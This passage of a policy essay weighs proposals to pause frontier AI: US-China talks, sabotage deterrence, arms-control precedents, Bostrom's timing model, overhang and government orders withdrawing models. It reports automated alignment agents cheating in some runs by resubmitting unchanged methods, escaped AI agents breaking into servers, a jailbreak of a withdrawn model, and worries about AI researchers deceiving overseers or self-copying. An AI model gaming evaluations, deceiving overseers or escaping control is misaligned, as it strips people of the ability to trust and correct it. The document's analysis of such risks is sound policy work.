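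In his public remarks at the two summits, Xi didn't ask for a pause or a limit on what models can do. "Human control" could mean a strict rule against building systems that people can't oversee, or just that China carries on as it is and watches its companies closely. Trump said that China's position was also to leave AI alone. That may be true of capability limits, but it doesn't fit very well with Xi's public call on the same day.

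Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected tighter American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A Fudan University commentary in May, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

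In May the United States and China agreed to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they define the term differently. The trade board they created that month covers "non-sensitive" goods and appears to leave out AI and advanced chips. An agreement to slow down would have to deal with both, since China is unlikely to accept a limit that leaves it permanently short of chips and behind in AI. But the United States may not want to give up the controls that it thinks keep it ahead.

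### The United Nations and the G20

Smaller countries have been more willing to ask for limits. During the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre's organisation reports that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

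The UN can make an agreement look legitimate, but it can't force one on the United States or China, because both can veto Security Council resolutions. Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 is a more practical size than the UN, and its leaders, including Trump and Xi, are due to meet in Miami in December. A compact would be most useful if it committed the United States and China to a shared test or a first inspection. Another statement that humans should stay in control would add little to what Xi has already said.

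In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) proposes starting with the companies instead. He wants the leading developers to agree on limits and ways to verify them, then take the agreement to Washington, Beijing and Brussels. This could save governments some technical work. But American companies can't control how their Chinese rivals behave, and Fauchet himself thinks voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

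### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the two countries could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

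According to this argument, a country that makes a dash for superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. Its rivals can stop it, since AI projects are easy to damage. They could begin by hacking the project or disrupting its supply of chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres and power plants. Because every country knows its rivals could do this, none would make the dash.

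In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with 0 instead of 4, a 25 percent chance of it reduces the expected payoff to 3, so racing no longer beats holding back together. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this standoff would arise without a treaty. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and possibly by installing off switches that both sides control.

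An important flaw in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a forecast about a rival's research, while mutual assured destruction lets it wait until an enemy attacks. The country may strike too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait so long that the rival already has an AI that can defend itself. Supporters answer that the early steps, such as corrupting a training run, needn't kill anyone, and that a country facing a rival's real bid for dominance would consider sabotage anyway. It would be safer if both sides had discussed the rules beforehand.

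A rival also has to know about the project. Supporters reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide, employees talk, and even an uncertain threat can deter. Their argument is fairly convincing while frontier AI needs tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers, but becomes less so as training methods improve and AI replaces the researchers.

The effects of even successful sabotage might not last. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer could recover faster if it had copies of its model in several places. Supporters of MAIM can point out that an attacker could strike again, and that a few months' delay might be enough to start negotiations. If so, MAIM is more useful for gaining time to reach an agreement than as a substitute for one.

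The threat of sabotage could also make the race worse. A country that expects sabotage has a reason to move its data centres underground, hide its progress and finish before anyone notices. Governments could reduce this danger by leaving their facilities exposed to attack, but each would do that only if it trusted the other to do the same, and the threat of sabotage was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

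### A plan for middle powers

Countries such as France and Britain can't win a race against the United States or China, and they would suffer if the winner dominated the world or lost control. One plan would have them act together before they lose their influence. It has four main steps:

1. They form a coalition that any country can join.
2. They announce which kinds of AI development they would treat as a threat to their survival, leaving some uncertainty about exactly when and how they would respond.
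3. They use these warnings to persuade the public and experts in the United States and China that refusing to cooperate is dangerous for everybody.
4. They invite both countries into an international body that would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites and control what people develop there.

The model for the new body is the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 put French and German coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under a shared authority. Each member could monitor the sites and stop dangerous work on its own as well as through the organisation. This is meant to prevent the organisation itself from becoming tyrannical.

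Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korea produces much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the European Union can close a large market to companies that break its rules. But the United States could respond with tariffs or threats to withdraw military protection. Chinese companies sell less in Europe and already lack ASML's best machines, so this pressure might mainly slow American companies.

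The warnings are also the most dangerous part of the plan. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and a vague threat from a nuclear power might frighten the United States or China into secrecy. Using control over supplies to demand inspections would be safer, and would work best if the coalition demanded them of both countries.

France and Germany were able to pool their coal and steel partly because they had just been through a terrible war and the United States supported the plan. Without a similar shock, the coalition may realistically have to aim for something more modest. It could train neutral inspectors, host a trial data centre and draft a treaty that the superpowers could take up after a serious accident.

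### Missiles, germs and chips

Arms control offers evidence about what happens when rivals promise to hold back. Fauchet notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation explains much of that restraint. Treaties that limit what countries build are a closer parallel to an AI slowdown.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the INF Treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Earlier agreements had relied mainly on satellites, but this one let inspectors in:

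- Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and the other sent people to check the list.
- Inspectors watched as the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.
- For 13 years, each side could make a limited number of visits at short notice.
- Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, where they could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

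The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections gave both sides confidence for years, but they couldn't preserve the treaties after relations broke down.

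The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on bad meat. Western intelligence agencies greatly underestimated the programme until defectors described it, starting in 1989.

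The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe it had. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove it. In the stag hunt, such distrust is enough to make a country race even if it would prefer to hold back.

Whether a treaty works depends on more than inspections. Missiles are easier to inspect than biological weapons because they are large, have few civilian uses and come from a small number of factories, whereas a laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons and its staff can quickly destroy the evidence. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological treaty, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Governments may also agree to inspections mostly when they already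 intend to comply, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

AI partly resembles both cases. Inspectors can count advanced chips and watch the few factories that make them, much as they counted missiles. But they can't easily tell harmless research from forbidden research on the same computers, and a better training method is as easy to hide as a laboratory culture. An agreement that limits large clusters therefore has a better precedent than one that bans certain research or training methods.

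China's record on arms control is mixed. It never joined the American and Russian nuclear treaties and has long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States. In September Trump pressed for three-way negotiations with Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). But China has admitted international inspectors to chemical plants since the late 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty applies the same rules to every member, which may make its inspections easier for China to accept than those in a deal designed by the United States.

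### Signs that either side would hold back

How the two governments handle even one incident could be useful evidence. If another AI agent escaped and its government told the other through the new channel before journalists found out, at least one side would have shown it was willing to share embarrassing information. If neither government used the channel during a public incident, it would be hard to expect honest reports about secret research.

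The two governments could then publish the same text, in English and Chinese, defining which military decisions a human must make. If they can't agree on that definition after both have endorsed human control, they are unlikely to agree on a limit for frontier models.

A better test would require both sides to give something up. Each government could choose one large data centre, stop a specified kind of training there for 90 days, and let the other's inspectors verify the pause. Neither would risk losing the race by pausing a single site. Amodei's doubts about an agreement would look justified if China refused equal inspections. If China accepted and the United States refused, American leaders could no longer blame China for the lack of an agreement.

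Even a successful trial wouldn't show what either country would do if it thought it was about to win. Showing that would require an agreement binding both countries, under which the leader delayed a model that it believed would extend its lead and its rival passed up the chance to overtake it. The United States and China haven't yet agreed on a limit that would test either of them in this way.

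## What would extra time buy, and what would it cost?

If governments or companies agreed to hold back, they would still have to decide when to start and how long to continue. Proposed lengths range from 14 days (Anthropic) to decades (MIRI). The right choice depends on what people would do with the time and what more capable AI would have achieved in the meantime.

### Delays measured in progress

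Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, slightly slower than the latest press reports of METR's figures suggest. A delay of d months then divides the task length AI would have reached by 2^(d/4). For a delay of six weeks, or about 1.4 months, that factor is about 1.3, so AI that would have completed a 50-hour task can complete one of about 39 hours instead.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put it at seven months. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI progressed twice as fast as the four-month trend.

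| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Six weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| One year | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| Two years | 11 | 64 | about 4,100 |

These figures assume that the trend would have continued and that the delay stops all progress. Neither is certain, and a company that puts off training a new model can still improve its old ones. Task length is also an imperfect measure of ability, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Nor does danger rise in proportion to task length. AI that completes tasks 64 times as long might pose no new danger, or it might have crossed the one threshold that matters for safety.

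A pause at one company can delay the frontier by less than the length of the pause. If the leader stops for six weeks and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the rival catches up after two weeks and keeps going, so the frontier is delayed by only two weeks, a factor of about 1.1. If the rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by the full six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

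### What people would do with the time

The Indian Express reports that Amodei would use extra time for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), more testing and running his company more carefully. Some of this work is quick. Anthropic's engineers found and fixed thousands of security issues after the company put off its next training run. The total doesn't show how many an attacker could have used or how many the engineers would have fixed anyway, but a few more weeks of security work plausibly make a company more secure. Nobody can confidently say the same of alignment, because researchers don't know how much work remains.

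Law and public choice take longer. Illinois allowed 18 months between signing its AI law and requiring audits. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Congressional elections come every two years, so most 90-day delays won't include one. A delay of a few weeks can therefore help engineers, but it does very little for lawmakers and voters unless they already have a proposal to consider.

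### Can AI do the safety research?

A month of delay would be worth more if AI could do much of the safety work. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar period of five to seven days.

A larger study came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, in repeated rounds:

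1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a training method.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code for cheating.
3. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent tried again.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150.

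The contest favoured the agents. They could learn from failed attempts, whereas the researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of its advantage was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

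More importantly, people had already worked out how to measure all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such measure and depends on judgments that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing work with an error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Researchers who know they have failed to align a system can hold it back, but they may release it if they wrongly believe they have succeeded.

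This evidence gives some support to pausing later. Suppose a safety team completes one unit of work a month with today's models and three with next year's. A six-month pause would yield 6 units now or 18 next year. If AI had also tripled the speed of capability research by then, the later pause would prevent three times as much of that research. But the team would be relying on a more capable model that might be deceiving it, so the argument holds only if people can still check and contain that model.

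### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 7 million in six weeks and 62 million in a year. Delaying advanced AI would add only the deaths it would have prevented. A one-year delay would mean about 31 million more deaths if AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and about 620,000 more if it would prevent 1 percent.

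Even with better AI, new medicines would need clinical trials, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly. The economic cost of delay is similarly uncertain. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so if AI eventually raised that by a tenth, a year's delay would cost about $12 trillion.

A pause can also push work towards less careful developers. Bostrom warns that research might move to uncooperative countries or continue in secret, and that a national security exemption could shift it from companies to the military, with less public oversight. This risk is largest when only the careful developers pause and smallest when every serious competitor does.

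If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, the public may also refuse the next one. If companies had followed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, the six-month pause it called for would have ended that September, long before AI agents broke into servers. Many people might have concluded that the warnings were false. But governments would have had some practice at stopping and checking frontier training, which they still lack.

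### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom weighs these costs against the gains in safety. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and asks what would be best for people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if it goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it gives people more expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

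Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The wait that gives the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

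| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

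In a fuller version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI becomes possible in five years, and safety work then goes very well for a few months before slowing down. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Chen and colleagues' results make the speed-up a little more plausible, at least for faults that people can measure, but its size is still Bostrom's guess.

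The eight-month wait depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a wait of nearly 11 years. The best waiting time also depends on how Bostrom values the future. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if all years of life count equally, but to wait 29 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. Longer waits would also make sense if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing.

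The largest assumption is that only people alive today count. In 2003 Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future generations also count. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also worried that selfish decision-makers would accept much higher risks.

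### A critic's answer

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom promises to consider them in later work, but Haggstrom isn't satisfied, because policymakers may act on the current paper. He also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

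Haggstrom's strongest point is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but his analysis shows why it matters. Old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon than young people with comfortable lives, and averaging over all of them can't settle who gets to decide.

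Bostrom could reply that a long halt also affects people who never agreed to it and will die before it ends, though governments can at least lift a halt. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the simple model, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. Few governments could defend launching at that level of risk to their voters, even if the arithmetic is correct.

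### Overhang

A pause could also make AI progress more sudden when it ends. The problem, known as overhang, develops in four steps:

1. A government bans large training runs but allows companies to keep making chips and researching better methods.
2. Companies fill their data centres with the new chips and test the new methods on small models.
3. The ban ends, and developers use everything they have saved up in their next large run.
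4. The new model is far more capable than the last one, and people have had no experience with the models that would have come in between.

Suppose the compute available for a training run doubles every year and training methods become three times as efficient, the rate MIRI uses. Effective compute then grows sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two. Without a pause, developers might spread that growth over four models, each using about 2.4 times as much effective compute as the last. If a two-year ban ended all at once, the first new model could use 36 times as much as the last model before the ban.

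Supporters of a pause reply that governments could lift the limit gradually, raising it by a factor of 2.4 every six months so that each new model is no bigger a jump than it would have been without the pause. Governments could also restrict chip production during the pause, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. And the overhang might be smaller than the example suggests, because companies that can't sell better models may buy fewer chips and hire fewer researchers.

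The reply is right if the authority that imposed the pause can still enforce limits while lifting it. But the worry about overhang applies if the pause expires on a fixed date, or collapses because a country leaves, a government changes or inspectors lose track of the chips. Better training methods make a gradual exit harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find smaller training runs. The longer a pause lasts, the more its safety depends on how it ends, because more overhang can build up. A six-week delay creates an overhang of at most six weeks of progress.

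### Pausing on a test result

During the 2023 debate over the Future of Life Institute's letter, some safety researchers who took extinction risk seriously still opposed a pause with a fixed start date. They preferred a conditional pause, which would begin only if a model failed an agreed test, as in GovAI's scheme for companies. A model might fail, for example, by completing most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

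One reason to wait until then is that researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones. A failed test would also give the public evidence of danger, which might persuade people to accept a longer pause. And people who doubt the danger lose little by agreeing to the rule, as with the thresholds that IFP wants.

The main objection is that the test might miss the danger or come too late. Some supporters of an immediate pause thought that because governments take years to reach agreement, they had to start before any model failed the test.

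Bostrom's model gives the conditional approach some support. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. His hypothetical tests are weak, since a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80 percent of the time. They still improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though by less than 4 percent, and only if the people in charge act on the results.

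Experience in 2026 suggests that acting on thresholds is the hard part, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each reached one of their own thresholds for AI-driven research and no law required either to stop. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has at least paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. This conditional pause covers only releases, and Anthropic decides when it has met the condition.

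### What would settle the length and the start

The best evidence on when to start a pause would come from repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with each new model, using the same faults and fresh hidden tests. If newer models found lasting fixes much faster, a later pause would achieve more. Researchers should also include problems that are hard to check. For example, they could secretly plant a flaw in a model, ask AI systems that do research whether the model is safe, and count how often they confidently miss the flaw. If newer systems missed such flaws as often as older ones, or were more persuasive when wrong, there would be a strong case for pausing before developers had to rely on them.

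To decide how long a pause should last, governments would need developers to publish how much safer their models became each month, as measured by outsiders with new tests. If the risk kept falling quickly, extending the pause would be easy to justify. If it stopped falling, more time by itself wouldn't help, and governments would have to choose between accepting the remaining risk and pausing for much longer while researchers looked for a different approach.

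Anthropic's six-week delay offers a small test of whether a pause gains any time. When the company's next model is ready, METR could compare it with the trend from before the delay. A model about six weeks behind that trend would suggest that the pause worked as intended. If the model is on the trend, Anthropic probably caught up through its other research, and the pause gained no time.

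## Which steps can be undone?

Supporters of a halt say governments can lift it later, while nobody can undo an uncontrolled superintelligence. Opponents of restriction answer that a government won't give up power over AI once it has it. Few steps on either side are fully reversible or fully permanent. Developers can withdraw some models within hours but can never recall others, and a government can cancel an order but keep the power to issue it again.

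### Publishing a model, or losing it

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours of a government order (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. Undoing the release would require every holder to delete every copy and someone to confirm that they had. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

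In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to take the copies down but could not stop them from spreading.

People can still reduce the harm a published model does, for example by fixing the software flaws it is good at finding. A developer can also keep a model on its own servers for a few months and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Waiting preserves the choice, because the developer can't take the weights back once they are published.

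Theft also creates copies that nobody can take back, and the owner may not know they exist. The thief's advantage over other developers should fade. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, then after a year a stolen model that nobody improved would manage tasks only an eighth as long as the best models could. But a model that can help build a biological weapon is no less dangerous once a better model exists, and one that can do AI research might not fall behind at all.

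### Handing over the research

Stopping an AI system that does research is usually easy. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Returning to research led by people is harder, and Nolan notes that Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. A company that wanted to go back would have to:

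1. Stop the agents and remove their access to code and chips.
2. Find out what they had changed in the software, the training data and the newer models.
3. Check those changes, or rebuild from the last version that people trusted.
4. Find enough staff who could still do the work themselves.

Suppose the agents made 10,000 changes a month and a skilled reviewer could check 20 a day. Reviewing one month's changes would take 25 people about a month. Reviewing a year's changes would take the same team a year, and the company's rivals would probably not wait. Rebuilding from an old version would be quicker but would lose the progress made since then. The company also couldn't make its staff forget a better training method that the agents had discovered.

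A developer that keeps trusted old versions and experienced researchers can therefore probably go back, but it would give up more by doing so with each generation of models. This is a judgement, since no frontier developer has tried it, and it assumes that the AI doesn't resist.

### Taking AI out of an institution

The US military has tried to remove one company's AI. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 6 March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to the order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion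 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September, almost seven months after the order, as the deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic.

So a department that had a huge budget, badly wanted to drop its supplier and could turn to other AI companies allowed itself at least half a year to undo about a year of use. An institution that had to manage without any AI would probably need much longer, especially if the people who knew the old methods had retired. Institutions could prepare by using several suppliers, keeping records that people can follow, and practising with the AI switched off. These measures cost money, and an organisation under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip them.

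### Four attempts to govern technology

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run of the underlying model had apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete, and that changing it would have taken a new bill and many months.

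That claim is a little too strong, because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, and the largest American developers were probably still spending more than $100 million on their best models. The law would still have covered them but missed a cheap model of similar ability. Earlier drafts had a definition that was easier to update, but legislators probably gave up that flexibility to win support, adding the cost threshold to reassure start-ups.

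The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became obsolete in much the same way. It made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay a royalty and build in a control that let people copy an original recording but not make copies of the copy. The act didn't cover ordinary computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it didn't cover a portable MP3 player either, because the player took its files from a computer. Congress has never repealed the act, which neither stopped people from building better music players nor protected musicians from mass copying. An outdated AI law could similarly let dangerous systems through.

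By contrast, the proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have blocked later corrections. It was meant to keep developers free, but it would have been one of the hardest measures on either side to undo. Winter and Bullock explain that the version the Senate removed in 2025 had been shortened from ten years to five and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. They still think Congress would have been unlikely to repeal it or to pass federal rules in its place. In the latest election, Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but that fell short of the 60 votes most bills need there to overcome a filibuster, even before any veto.

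The US government has ended at least one research pause. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It said the pause would last until experts had assessed the risks and officials had written a new policy. The National Institutes of Health allowed some projects to resume early and lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous work of this kind.

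The pause on virus research ended after just over three years, partly because officials had said at the start what they were waiting for. But it affected only about 20 projects, and one government controlled their funding. A worldwide halt on frontier AI would involve far more money and at least two rival governments, so the virus pause gives little reason to expect that such a halt would end as smoothly.

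Governments have also reversed rules on AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Federal agencies can move faster. About four months after the Biden administration issued a rule putting model weights under export control, the Trump administration withdrew it. These reversals are evidence against the claim that regulation only grows, though they will worry anyone who was relying on the rules.

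### When a government can switch off a model

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially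 stop all new frontier releases.

The government first let some American users back onto Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including looking for and addressing security risks.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or code, so calling this an export of the technology by Anthropic is a considerable stretch. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, although the order covered nearly all foreigners. A lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, challenged the government's reading.

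The government reversed its decision in under three weeks, but it kept the power to issue such orders. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that agencies hadn't reviewed the order together and didn't need to. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Every frontier developer now has to plan for the possibility of receiving a similar letter.

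The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic has lasted much longer. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and in March he declared it a supply chain risk under two laws.

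Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one law, which covers adversaries who might compromise a military system, and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other, broader law. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also excused the department for not following the required procedure before acting, because it thought the procedure wouldn't have changed the decision.

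Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case.

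Both episodes support the fear that officials will use broad powers over AI in ways Congress never clearly approved, but they don't show that governments should have no such powers. Winter and Bullock say the government appears to have abused its authority against Anthropic, but also note that in a real emergency people might want it to exclude a dangerous model quickly. They see no full solution, but as a partial safeguard they suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

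### Do emergency powers outlast emergencies?

Temporary measures often outlast the crisis that prompted them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents renew many of them almost automatically. The emergency that President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979 is still in force, although Iran released the hostages in January 1981.

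Export controls, the rules that the government used against Fable 5, outlasted the temporary law behind them. Congress let that law lapse in August 2001, but presidents kept the rules in force with an emergency declaration until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

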